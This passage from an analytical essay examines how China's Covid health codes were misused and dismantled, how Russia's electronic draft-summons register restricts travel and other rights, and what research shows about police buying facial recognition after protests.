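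A friend of Tao's had more trouble in October. A text message linked her to an infected person at a quarantine hotel she had never visited. The helpline could not change codes during maintenance. The district disease control centre sent her to the neighbourhood office, which forwarded complaints only from people with a ticket out of the city that day. A worker there said that many departments could assign a yellow code but that the office could not cancel one. The next day the same worker forwarded the complaint anyway, and the code turned green within seconds.

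The system made so many mistakes that it needed manual changes. But these changes also made a person's freedom to travel depend on who answered the phone, and gave many offices the power to take that freedom away.

### Why almost nobody could refuse

The law did not strictly require anyone to have a code. Yu calls the arrangement "soft coercion", because people needed a code for buses, banks, shops and hospitals. People without smartphones were in effect refusing the code, though they had not chosen to. Yu describes an elderly woman who could not renew her health insurance at a bank, and an old man who had to get off a bus although he had paid the fare. Moving to another city, the usual way out of a scheme like Meritown's, did not help because every province had a code.

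Refusing tests did not work either. Zhao's aunt in Shenzhen had lung surgery in August 2022 and could not go out for a test. Her code turned yellow, and an official phoned to warn that it would turn red. She accepted the red code and promised to stay at home, and the official agreed not to send anyone to her home. Refusing was easier for people who could work at home and order food than for delivery riders.

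Refusing to use a health code was harder when infections rose and easier when they fell. By late April 2020 Shanghai and Hangzhou had largely stopped checking codes while other cities were checking more, according to TechNode's *Has anyone seen your health code lately* (2020). In October 2022 a district of Shenzhen required a negative test from the previous 24 hours to enter shops and restaurants, so a person who visited them every day needed about 30 tests a month. Most of this tightening was a response to outbreaks, so it is not evidence that the system was becoming entrenched.

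Some of the growth came from the system itself. In 2022 Beijing prepared to check passengers' codes automatically when they boarded public transport. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned on Weibo that this would connect facial recognition with health and travel records. Her post disappeared within 24 hours (Zhong 2022, *China's COVID Apps*).

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

On 18 April 2022 four small banks in the central province of Henan shut their online services, supposedly for an upgrade, and then stopped withdrawals at their counters. They had attracted savers from across the country, allegedly by offering much higher interest than the big state banks. Hundreds of customers travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money back and protest outside the banking regulator.

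In June their codes began to turn red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes a depositor in Qingdao who was planning a trip to Zhengzhou. She scanned Zhengzhou's code on 11 June and saw it turn red. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too, although she had not left home. On 14 June another depositor, in Zhengzhou, found that her code and those of four relatives in the same household registration were red. All five turned green the same day, after intensive press coverage.

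The city's Party disciplinary body announced an inquiry on 17 June and published its findings on 22 June. It counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, of whom 446 had arrived and 871 were outside the province. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* names the five people responsible. Feng Xianbin, who headed the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision with the deputy head, Zhang Linlin. Two officials responsible for social stability and health codes carried it out with a manager from the city's big data company. Feng lost all Party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits.

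The findings did not explain how officials had obtained the banks' customer data. Chen Zhi, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Sixth Tone that the penalties were internal Party discipline and that legal liability remained an open question.

New red codes appeared on 7 and 8 July. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) quotes Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong province, whose code was red at 6 a.m. Two hours later she called Zhengzhou's hotline, and the code turned green within minutes. The city's data bureau blamed a system upgrade and said it had fixed the errors by 8 a.m., which is consistent with the timing of Jia's call. But a random fault would not single out depositors in several provinces, and about 400 of them had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The system may still have held the list from June, though no official said so.

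### Five people and a list of names

The officials could use the codes against protesters without building anything new. The system already identified people by their national identity numbers, so anyone with access could give red codes to everyone on a list of bank customers. Staff had the power to change colours by hand because the automatic results were so often wrong. Guards and ticket inspectors enforced the codes without knowing why they had been assigned, since a depositor's red code looked the same as a patient's. Stopping 871 people outside the province by ordinary means would have required help from police in many other places.

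The red codes also punished people before they could protest. Meritown put its penalties for petitioning in writing, but Zhengzhou had no such rule, and Henan's regulations forbade what the officials did. A study of the written rules would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Henan's regulations provided grounds for punishing the officials afterwards but did not stop them in time. The misuse came to light because more than a thousand people had the same experience at once and told reporters, whereas one person would have found it much harder to prove. In December 2021 the human rights lawyer Xie Yang was on his way to visit a dissident's mother when he found at the airport that his code was red, and no official inquiry followed. The red codes did not end the bank protests, which continued through the summer until the authorities announced partial repayment.

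### The end of the checks

The codes were popular at first. In July 2020 the state newspaper People's Daily polled 5,928 people, who gave them an average of 8.49 out of 10. Chen traces the later loss of support to the Zhengzhou affair and to restrictions that blocked fire exits, separated families and kept patients from medical help. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in Xinjiang during a lockdown, thousands of people across China joined the country's largest protests since 1989.

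On 7 December 2022 the government abandoned its "zero-Covid" policy of stopping every outbreak through tests, quarantines and lockdowns. The travel code went offline at 12 a.m. on 13 December, according to The China Project's *The end of China's national COVID-tracking app*. The telecoms companies then erased its data, as South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code data* reported. Local codes took longer to disappear. Most people were still using them to enter shops and offices when the travel code ended, according to Medical Xpress (2022). By February 2023 public places no longer checked them.

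The reversal was abrupt, and hospitals were soon short of staff and supplies. Some epidemiologists forecast millions of deaths. A slower end, with more vaccinations among the very old, would probably have been safer, but the policy had made a gradual end difficult.

### Deleted, merged or kept

The central government left decisions about the local data to local officials, who chose differently:

| Place | The code | The data |
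|---|---|---|
| Guangdong | Service ended | Province said in February 2023 that it had deleted everything |
| Wuxi | City shut it down with other Covid apps, 40 in all | City destroyed one billion records in March 2023 |
| Beijing | Merged into the government services platform | City promised "timely removal" of disease control data |
| Guizhou | Merged into the provincial services platform | Province announced no full deletion |
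| Shanghai | Became a permanent city code | City announced no full deletion |

The evidence that Guangdong deleted its data is the province's own statement. Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu, invited outside auditors and notaries to watch its deletion, according to Asia News Network's *Wuxi city destroys Covid-related data to protect privacy* (2023). Their presence could not rule out that another agency had already copied the data. A person close to one provincial capital's data system told the South China Morning Post that its records would probably end up in a police database.

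In 2021 the State Council barred other uses of data collected for disease control and required health codes to be destroyed or "properly handled" after the pandemic. China's data protection law also requires operators to delete personal information once they no longer need it. But Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said enforcement against local governments was very weak. Zha Yunfei of Zhejiang University, who had discussed the matter with local officials, found that they had little incentive to destroy data they hoped to use.

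Hangzhou had hoped from the start to make its code permanent. In May 2020 its health commission proposed a version that would grade each resident's health in shades from green to red. Walking 15,000 steps would add 5 points, smoking five cigarettes would deduct 3 and drinking 200 ml of alcohol would deduct 1.5. The commission also wanted to rank companies and neighbourhoods by their members' scores. Many people objected online that the plan was intrusive and could lead to discrimination. The Hangzhou code that Xiaohan Zhang described in 2022 still had only three colours.

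Other proposals still included a lasting code. In late 2022 the government published a plan to digitise health information by 2025, including what Asia Times describes as "one code for all", which would link identity numbers to health records. A related hashtag drew more than 38 million views on Weibo, according to RNZ's *China's planned national digital health code system raises concerns over state surveillance*. In Jin's *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related Data as China Ditches Health Code* (2022), Fudan University professor Zheng Lei suggested letting people use the code voluntarily as an electronic ID when visiting doctors, libraries and museums, provided that agencies stopped pooling their data behind it.

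Shanghai came closest to keeping its health code after the pandemic. In December 2022 its data centre said the code supported other public services besides disease control, and Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023) reported the plan to make it permanent. A code that people use for convenience is much less threatening than one they must show at every door, but the city could bring back that requirement by ordering guards to check the code.

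Some of the staff and local networks behind the codes also predated them or served other purposes. In 2020 Shenzhen recruited more than 16,000 community data workers under an older project for managing migrants. By March 2020 Kunming had built 134 "smart communities" where guards collected information that went straight to the police. Ending the code checks did not by itself undo either arrangement.

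In December 2023, when respiratory infections filled hospitals, rumours spread on WeChat that the codes had returned, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hundreds of Patients Flock to Chinese Hospitals*. When infections rose again in July 2026, a health expert quoted in China Daily's *China's COVID-19 levels low despite recent uptick* (2026) called Covid a common respiratory virus and said there was no need for undue concern.

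### Why so large a system could stop

The software behind the codes was cheap, but enforcement was expensive because cities had to pay for guards, tests and quarantine, and businesses lost customers. In 2020 TechNode described Hangzhou's checkpoints as labour-intensive, and the city dropped most of them as soon as cases fell. The faster-spreading Omicron variant made it much harder to keep infections at zero. If cost was the main reason the codes ended, cheaper systems are less likely to be reversed. The court's list of defaulters costs little to run, so no finance official has a strong reason to end it. But cost alone does not explain when the codes ended, because the policy had been expensive for many months. The policy also made money for some firms, including Shenzhen's testing companies, which expanded across the country.

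The codes also had a single stated purpose. Once the government stopped trying to prevent every infection, shops and stations had no reason to check colours, and few institutions had built anything else around them. Zhao Hong, a law professor in Beijing, argued in People's Daily that health apps no longer had "any legitimacy", as Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data* reported. Credit files are easier for officials to defend because lenders, landlords and employers all use them. This suggests that a system confined to one purpose is easier to reverse, particularly if the law says when that purpose ends. But a stated purpose did not protect the depositors in Zhengzhou, and Shanghai kept its code by giving it new purposes.

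The timing best fits a change of mind among the leadership. The expense and the stated purpose both dated from 2020, but the government kept its policy until about two weeks after the protests began. The protests may have caused the decision or only hastened it, since Omicron was already spreading. Either way, people changed the system by protesting, at considerable risk, when leaving it was almost impossible.

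Few institutions resisted the leadership's decision, probably because of the codes' cost and single purpose. A system that depends on such a decision can end within days, but the leadership can also restore it. The provinces took 39 days to adopt their first codes in 2020. They would need less time now, because people know how to use the codes and some platforms are still running.

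## Russia's register of draft summonses

Russia keeps a register of the men whom the army has ordered to report to an enlistment office. From the day a conscript's summons appears there, the law bars him from leaving the country. Most men aged 18 to 30 must do a year of military service. They then join the reserve, and the government can call them up again in a mobilisation. Russians who wanted to avoid the army could move abroad, as a great many did in 2022, whereas moving to another province did not free anyone from China's health codes.

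### How men avoided a paper summons

Until 2023, enlistment officers generally had to deliver paper summonses in person, which made the draft easy to avoid, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System*. A man who lived away from his registered address or did not open the door had not received the summons, so he had not disobeyed it.

In September 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation for the war in Ukraine, with a target of 300,000 reservists. A reservist who did not want to fight could leave the country, or stay and ignore the summons. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as nonsense* (2026) explains that the penalty for ignoring it was at most a fine of 3,000 roubles, then about $50, because the criminal offence of draft evasion covered only conscripts. Hundreds of thousands of men left, according to The Moscow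 Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Conscripted Men With Expanded FSB Powers*, a number on the same scale as the call-up. The exact number is uncertain, since border counts do not show why people left, and some of those who crossed into neighbouring countries later went home.

The government responded with a law that made both routes harder. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 11 April 2023 and Putin signed it three days later. According to 7x7's *A communist from Komi says that the law allowing for the electronic* (2023), Oleg Mikhailov, a Communist representative from the Komi region, said the Duma had adopted it with violations. In October 2023 the maximum fine for ignoring a summons also rose tenfold, to 30,000 roubles.

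### From a posting to a driving ban

The amended law on military duty sets out what happens after an enlistment office issues a summons. Suppose, for illustration, that the register posts one for a conscript on 1 October, with an appointment on 15 October:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 October | The conscript may no longer leave Russia |
| 8 October | The summons counts as delivered, if it did not already |
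| 15 October | Missing the appointment without a valid excuse risks a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 roubles |
| After 4 November | He may not drive, borrow, register property or a vehicle, or register as a sole trader or as self-employed |

The register generates the travel ban on the same day as the summons. The military commissar, who runs the enlistment office, signs the ban electronically, and it then goes automatically to the Interior Ministry and the FSB, the security service whose guards control the border. The April 2023 version of the law banned travel only once the summons counted as delivered, which could give a conscript up to a week to leave the country. By August 2023 legislators had changed the law so that the ban starts on the day the summons is posted.

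A draft summons can now count as delivered even if the man never receives it. Andrey Kartapolov, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, said that a summons would count as received as soon as it appeared in a man's online account (Meduza's *Russian State Duma introduces legislation to ban citizens from leaving country*). The account is on Gosuslugi, the state website where Russians pay fines and apply for passports. If a man has no account, and neither the post nor his employer has reached him, the summons counts as delivered seven days after posting. The political analyst Stanovaya (2023) pointed out in *Russia’s New Conscription Law Brings the Digital Gulag Much, Much Closer* that the penalties therefore reach people who do not use the internet.

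The further bans, which also apply to reservists, start 20 days after a missed appointment and hurt some people much more than others. A taxi driver can no longer do his job, and a couple about to buy a flat with a mortgage may have to give up the purchase. A student who owns nothing loses little beyond the foreign travel that was already banned. Regional governments may also withhold benefits and other support.

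All of these penalties follow fixed rules rather than a learned model. The register checks whether a date has passed and whether anyone has recorded an appearance or an excuse. The commissar signs, but the law does not require him to consider the man's circumstances first, so in practice enforcement is automated.

The law calls the bans temporary but sets no maximum length. They end when the register records that the man has come to the office or had a valid excuse. Valid excuses include an illness that left him unable to work, a close relative's grave illness or funeral, and events beyond his control, all of which he must prove with documents. Some summonses order a conscript to report for departure to a military unit, and he can then lift the travel ban only by starting the service he wanted to avoid.

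### The files behind the register

The register draws on other agencies' files, so officials can use it to find people whom an officer with a paper summons could not. The files cover home addresses, jobs, education, tax filings, pension records, medical data and court history, according to The Moscow Times, and electoral records, according to Stanovaya. Citizens must also supply information themselves. The fine for not reporting a new job, address or marriage is 1,000 to 5,000 roubles, and for not reporting a stay abroad of more than six months it is 5,000 to 15,000.

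Combining these files was harder than writing the penalties. After the 2022 mobilisation, Putin told several agencies to create a single digital register. Enlistment offices digitised much of their own data, but the Defence Ministry did not want to give civilian officials access to its databases, and no law required other agencies to share theirs. Stanovaya describes the April 2023 law as the Kremlin's way of speeding up work on the register.

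Other agencies then act on the result, much as Chinese agencies do under joint punishment. Interior Ministry Order No. 426, issued in June 2023, sets out how police restrict a person's right to drive when the register contains a decision against them. The police need to know only that the decision exists.

### From test regions to the airport

Building the register took much longer than passing the law. An April 2024 government decree gave the digital ministry until 31 October to create it, and the Defence Ministry was to take it over the next day. Tests began in three regions. In May 2025 the notice describing these tests disappeared, and Idite Lesom, an exiled organisation that helps Russians avoid military service, concluded that the register was working nationwide.

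That conclusion seems to have been premature. *Delivery of conscription summonses*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a commissar's statement that enlistment officers in the Bryansk region were connected to the register only in August 2025. By 31 October lawyers had recorded electronic summonses in 20 regions. Artem Klyga, a lawyer with the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, told the agency in October that only the travel ban was in use, although the law also provided for bans on driving, borrowing and registering property.

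Border guards gained direct access to the data in the summer of 2025, according to Mash, a Telegram channel believed to have ties to the security services. According to The Moscow Times, guards take a man with a summons to a separate area, where a supervisor gives him a written warning that he could face criminal prosecution if he does not report for service.

The first refusals are hard to verify. In September 2025 Russian media reported that guards at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport had stopped a man who was due for a medical examination. The Movement of Conscientious Objectors doubted the case because his document did not name the enlistment office behind the ban. Huseyn Aliyev, a researcher whom EUAA interviewed, knew of men whom officials had kept off planes, detained or fined in 2024 and 2025, and of others who were able to leave because the border system did not show their summonses.

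Complaints rose sharply in March 2026, when the register went into full operation, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026). People had been able to avoid Russian airports by leaving through Belarus, since the border between the two countries has few checks. In April a conscript from St Petersburg was unable to leave that way. The Movement took this as evidence that the two countries' border services had begun to exchange data.

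### Fifty out, twenty-three stopped

Idite Lesom has published the only detailed figures on conscripts' attempts to leave Russia. Between 18 and 31 August 2026 it heard from 73 who had tried to leave directly, of whom 50 succeeded. Of 11 who tried through Belarus, four succeeded.

A refusal rate of 32 per cent would be a serious overestimate for conscripts in general. *Russian Conscripts Increasingly Blocked From Leaving the Country, Rights Group Reports*, by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, includes the organisation's own warning that these men do not represent all conscripts. They wrote in because they had a summons, faced a restriction or doubted that guards would let them through, whereas men who leave without trouble have no reason to write. The sample is also tiny compared with border traffic, since 19,000 to 20,000 people a day passed through Verkhny Lars, a single road crossing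 into Georgia, in mid-August.

The same count leaves out men who see a ban against their names and stay at home, so the figures cannot show how many people the register keeps in Russia. They do show that enforcement was real but patchy in the sixth month of full operation.

Individual cases suggest why. One man checked the register before a flight from Moscow to Yerevan and found no ban, but guards at passport control told him he could not leave. When he checked again a few minutes later, the ban was there. Another man, who had lived in Indonesia for several years, came home for two weeks and could not go back. A third crossed the land border into Kazakhstan even though the register showed a travel ban and other penalties against him. A conscript with a valid deferment and a summons for a medical examination was able to fly to Yerevan because no ban appeared in his case.

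### The reservist who had kept his appointment

The Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026), citing Idite Lesom, reports that a 24-year-old man from the Rostov region tried to fly abroad from Krasnodar on 2 September 2026. Guards took him aside at passport control and about an hour later gave him a notice that he was temporarily barred from leaving Russia.

He had finished his compulsory service in 2024 and was in the reserve. In November 2025 his enlistment office had summoned him to check the details in its records. He says he went, and staff pasted a mobilisation order into his military papers while he was there. The register nevertheless listed this summons as "citizen did not appear", and the office based the travel ban on that entry. He had seen no ban in the register before his trip.

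If his account is right, the register contained one wrong entry and the rest of the system acted on it as designed. The ban is odd even if he did miss the appointment, because under the August 2023 text the immediate travel ban covers only men liable to conscription, and the penalties for a missed appointment do not include a travel ban. Idite Lesom had believed until then that electronic summonses did not stop reservists from travelling. It called this the first such case it knew of and warned against concluding from a single report that all reservists now face a ban.

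The enlistment office that made the entry also has to correct an error like this, much as American lenders judge disputes over their own reports. Once staff record that the man appeared, the register generates a decision to lift the bans, the commissar signs it and the other agencies receive it automatically. The man can also appeal against the bans to the draft authorities or a court, but Stanovaya notes that the restrictions will probably have taken effect by then. The reservist was trying to get the number of the decision against him, but could not even download the extract that contains it.

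Border guards may still see a travel ban in their system after an enlistment office has lifted it. A conscript from Novosibirsk learned of his summons only when guards stopped him at the airport. His enlistment office lifted the restrictions, but two days later guards stopped him again because the ban still appeared in their system. Someone in his position may have to buy a new ticket each time he wants to check whether the ban is gone.

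### Penalties for Russians abroad

Men who left Russia in 2022 generally kept their Russian bank accounts, flats and passports. In July 2026 the Duma passed a package of laws that can deprive some Russians abroad of all three. The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Targeting Exiled Russians Convicted in Absentia* (2026) reports that Putin signed the main law on 4 August and that it took effect the same day.

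The law applies only to people abroad who are evading punishment for a crime or for certain administrative offences. These offences include "discrediting" the armed forces, calling for sanctions, taking part in an "undesirable organisation" and breaking the rules for "foreign agents", a label the state gives many of its critics. The law would probably cover a conscript convicted of draft evasion in his absence. It would not cover a reservist who owed only a fine for a missed appointment, because that offence is not on the list.

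The Justice Ministry keeps a separate register of these people, and the prosecutor general or a deputy can add names to it. The ministry shares the entries with the police, the FSB, the bailiffs, the tax service, the property registry and the central bank, among others. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, quotes the Duma deputy Alexei Zhuravlev as saying that an entry automatically triggers the blocks. The state freezes the person's money and property and cuts off their access to online banking and online public services. Consulates cannot issue them a new passport. Pensions and other payments go into a special account, from which the state can collect the person's debts. A commission can grant an allowance to close relatives who have no income.

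The state broadcaster Vesti (2026) counts 14 of these measures, which include all six of the penalties that conscripts and reservists face after 20 days. Stanovaya warned in April 2023 that nothing would stop the government from extending the approach to other areas, and the new measures are close to what she predicted. The Duma might have chosen the same penalties without the earlier law, but the police, the tax service and the property registry already had a model for applying them.

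Officials present the law as a way to make punishment inevitable. Vasily Piskarev, one of its sponsors, said that other countries had refused more than a hundred Russian extradition requests in a year, including 29 for people accused of corruption and 23 for alleged terrorists. This is a reasonable argument for freezing a convicted embezzler's assets, but it does not explain why the law also covers people whose offence was criticising the army. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, denied that the law persecuted the opposition and called those who leave and harm the country traitors.

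Lawyers and human rights defenders quoted by Radio Svoboda (2026), RFE/RL's US-funded Russian service, called the law one on de facto loss of citizenship. *The state duma Is Establishing a System of Total Control Over Fugitives* (2026), from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, argues that the law also serves to make emigration more expensive before a possible new mobilisation. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in that reading, but the text of the law supports part of it. Russians living abroad could once criticise the war with less to fear, but the law now penalises their dissent through their property at home. Someone who owes only a fine can presumably escape the penalty by paying it, but someone with a prison sentence would have to return and serve it.

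### Ordinary enforcement of a lawful duty

The Russian government defends the register of summonses as a way to make people do what the law already required. Conscription existed long before the war, and the old system favoured men who knew how to avoid an officer at the door. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described the changes as making the system more "modern, efficient and convenient". The bans are also meant to end as soon as a man reports. Russia is not alone in using travel bans or penalties unrelated to the duty being enforced. Ukraine has barred most men of military age from leaving since the 2022 invasion, and American states suspend driving licences over unpaid child support.

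This defence works better for the later penalties than for the travel ban. A man who loses the right to drive has missed an appointment, if the record is correct. A conscript loses the right to travel before the appointment, possibly before he knows about it, and even if he intends to attend. Courts in many countries also restrict travel before a trial, but a judge first considers whether the defendant is likely to flee. The Russian ban also applies whatever the summons is for. Enlistment offices send summonses throughout the year, sometimes only to confirm personal details, and a conscript may not leave Russia until he has dealt with one.

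The rules do not link a summons to criticism of the government, so the register has no written penalty for dissent like the one Meritown applied to petitioners. But officials choose whom to summon, and in September 2022 police handed draft papers to men they had detained at protests against the mobilisation. An official could now summon a protester without meeting him, and the travel ban would follow automatically. No such case is known, though a summons sent because of a protest would look like any other.

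Stanovaya's prediction that exclusion from the system would mean "social death" was an exaggeration for most people by the autumn of 2026. Many conscripts could still leave the country, and there was little evidence that officials were applying the other bans widely. But leaving was harder than in 2022, when a conscript could usually walk through passport control. He now risked being turned back in Moscow or Minsk.

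Use of the register explains only some of this. The Duma chose the penalties, and another Duma could repeal them. The data connections are different, because each enlistment office that joins makes a person more likely to have an entry, and each border post that joins makes that entry more likely to be enforced. Agencies that have already connected their systems can also enforce a new list with little extra work, as Pierson would expect.

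No court, legislature or protest has reversed any part of the system. Stanovaya recalls that the Russian authorities abandoned digital passes during the pandemic for fear of public discontent, but she thought resistance to the draft register unlikely because most people would not feel its effects at once. Conscripts who expect to feel them have a strong reason to leave before a summons arrives. Some Russians left in 2026 amid rumours of another mobilisation, Litvinova reported for the Associated Press in September (*Some Russians are fleeing abroad, citing draft fears*). Putin had called the rumours "complete nonsense" on 1 September, but a man who believed him and waited would have had no time to leave if the rumours were true.

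## Facial recognition and protest in China

Facial recognition software compares a face in a camera image with photographs in a database and returns the closest match. Unlike the court's list of defaulters or Meritown's table of points, it relies on machine learning, because nobody can write out the rules that tell one face from another. With a picture of a crowd and a database of identity photographs, police can use it to name people who never showed a document. Residents have no account to close, and can avoid the cameras only by covering their faces or keeping away from the places that have them.

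Facial recognition might directly discourage the protests that could end its use. Protest helped to end the health codes, and cameras that can identify protesters make the next protest riskier. If fewer people then protest, the police are under less pressure to give up the cameras.

### How much dissent people express

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a model of people deciding how openly to object. Each person has a level of desired dissent between 0 and 1 and chooses how much of it to express. Someone who expresses less than they want to is self-censoring. The authority tolerates dissent up to a limit and punishes whatever it sees above that limit. Its surveillance, v, also runs from 0 to 1, and the chance that it sees an act of dissent of size a is

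v + (1 − v)·a

With no surveillance, the authority will probably notice a mass rally but will miss a muttered complaint. With full surveillance (v = 1), it notices both. Facial recognition raises v because it can identify a person in the middle of a crowd.

People in the model gain from acting as they wish and lose from punishment. A person with desired dissent d gets b·(1 − d + a), minus any punishment, where b is the person's boldness, meaning how much they mind keeping quiet. Punishment can be uniform, the same for every offence above the limit, like the lower grade that Meritown prescribed for petitioners. It can also be proportional, growing with the offence, like a speeding fine.

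Suppose a factory worker has a desired dissent of 0.8, enough to join a street protest, and the authority tolerates only 0.2, roughly a private grumble. The worker's boldness is 3, so protesting is worth 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 more than grumbling. The punishment is uniform and lowers the worker's utility by 2.

| | Surveillance 0.2 | Surveillance 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the authority sees the worker protest | 84% | 96% |
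| Expected punishment | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Gain from protesting | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| The worker's choice | Protests | Grumbles |

The law and the penalty are the same in both columns, so the better cameras alone keep the worker at home. A milder critic, with a desired dissent of 0.5, stays quiet even under the weaker surveillance, because the average loss from speaking up (1.2) exceeds the gain (0.9). Uniform punishment therefore silences moderate critics first. Officials who hear only from the angriest people may then conclude that all their critics are extremists.

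Proportional punishment has the opposite effect. If the authority imposes a penalty of 5 for each unit of dissent above the limit and surveillance is 0.2, the worker does best by expressing 0.35, perhaps by signing a petition but skipping the protest. Someone who wants to express only 0.3 speaks freely. Daymude and colleagues see this pattern in the Chinese "lying flat" meme of 2021, in which people expressed dissatisfaction with overwork mostly online, where the risk was low. When surveillance rises to 0.8, the worker goes back to grumbling.

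The model also includes an authority that learns. In simulations with 100,000 people, it makes a small random change to its tolerance, severity or surveillance in each round and keeps the change if it lowers the sum of the dissent people express and the punishments it hands out. In one run the authority first loosened its rules until it allowed everything, because punishing nearly everybody made that sum too high. It then tightened the rules gradually, and people dissented a little less at each step. By round 5,000 almost all of them were silent, so the authority could threaten very severe punishments without carrying many out.

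This is a kind of lock-in, since a harsh policy becomes easy to enforce only once most people have stopped objecting. But the authority almost never reached suppression when people were bold enough on average and wanted to dissent only moderately. Daymude and colleagues conclude that defiance helps most early on. They cite China's Green Dam filtering software, which a public backlash postponed in 2009, although it later returned in another form.

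The model makes two simplifications that matter for facial recognition. Surveillance is free for the authority, so the model cannot show what happens when cameras get cheaper. The authority also knows exactly how much dissent people express, including dissent it did not see, which no real government knows.

### What police buy after a protest

The best evidence on real protests comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines three sets of data: 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports; nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019; and the software registrations of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with such firms. In one of them, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province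 ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population.

Prefectures, which are cities together with their surrounding counties, bought more facial recognition for their police in the quarter after unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest raised purchases by 0.2 standard deviations. Judging by the averages in the data, that is roughly 18 more events and 0.7 more contracts, compared with 2.4 events and 1.7 contracts in a typical quarter. The effect is moderate, and few prefectures ever had that much extra unrest.

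Controlling for output, population and tax revenue barely changed the link between unrest and facial recognition purchases. This makes it less likely that the link arose because fast-growing cities had both more protests and more money for technology. The timing also suggests that unrest led to the purchases, which rose only slightly before it, jumped in the following quarter and then fell back.

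The researchers also used the weather to test whether unrest itself led police to buy more. A thunderstorm may affect whether people gather on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country, but it has no obvious connection with a police budget. If police also buy more after unrest that the weather explains, a hidden local trend is unlikely to be the cause. Software chose the most useful predictors from 18 weather measurements, which limited the researchers' freedom to pick convenient ones. With this method, the estimated effect grew to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone, ignoring unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

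Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and more of those they hired had desk jobs. This suggests that the police were using the software, since a department that bought it only to impress its superiors would have had no reason to reorganise its staff.

### Fewer protests, more software

It is harder to find out whether the software reduces protest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually accompanies unrest and tested whether it had less effect on protest where the police already owned more of the technology.

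One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many cameras, but cameras without the software made no detectable difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result probably does not just reflect modern or well-run local government. The estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the test the plausible range runs from almost no reduction to about half.

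The firms benefited too. The researchers followed companies that won their first police contract in a place where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these companies released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers such as shops. The firms' output had not been growing unusually fast before the contract. Police contracts bring in money and often give firms access to government data, which they can reuse in other products.

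Any government contract might help a firm, so the study also compared police contracts with other public contracts in the same areas of unrest. Police contracts led to about 10 more products than the others did. After an adjustment for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues reply that the adjustment removes part of what they want to measure, since a bigger contract is one way police demand helps a firm. Police contracts also made firms 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting, roughly tripling a very low rate.

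### The loop and its weak links

Together, these findings describe a loop in which unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, the technology discourages protest, and the contracts help firms write better software for police to buy next. In Arthur's terms, each purchase raises the value of the next. Such a system would entrench itself, because its use would both discourage protest by people who might have it removed and fund the industry that supplies it.

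Beraja and colleagues tested each link in the loop separately, and nobody has tested the whole loop. They measured police technology by counting contracts and did not record how good the software was, so their data cannot show whether programs written after a police contract suppress protests better than the ones they replaced.

If police buy facial recognition after unrest and it reduces unrest, they no longer have that reason to buy more. The loop continues only if quiet cities keep buying, whether from caution, habit or the firms' persuasion. That is quite likely, but the study found that the increase in purchases faded within a few quarters.

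The data end in 2020, so they don't cover the nationwide protests of November 2022. The researchers do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, and they accept that the risk of a government seizing firms' property could cancel out the gains in innovation.

Evidence from other countries supports the first link. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they have domestic unrest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, from American number-plate cameras to a policing platform in Xinjiang. Four of them followed a security crisis, according to *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026). One of the six, Sfera, lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces. Police have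 used it to identify people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before the next one. Six hand-picked cases cannot establish how common this is, but Sfera shows how a payment service can be used to punish dissent.

### False alarms and frightened people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that such systems can give rulers the control they hope for. They mainly criticize attempts to predict who will cause trouble. A predictive system scores people for risk, and somebody has to choose the score at which police step in. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more harmless people, and raising it lets more opponents go undetected. Better software reduces both kinds of error but doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold.

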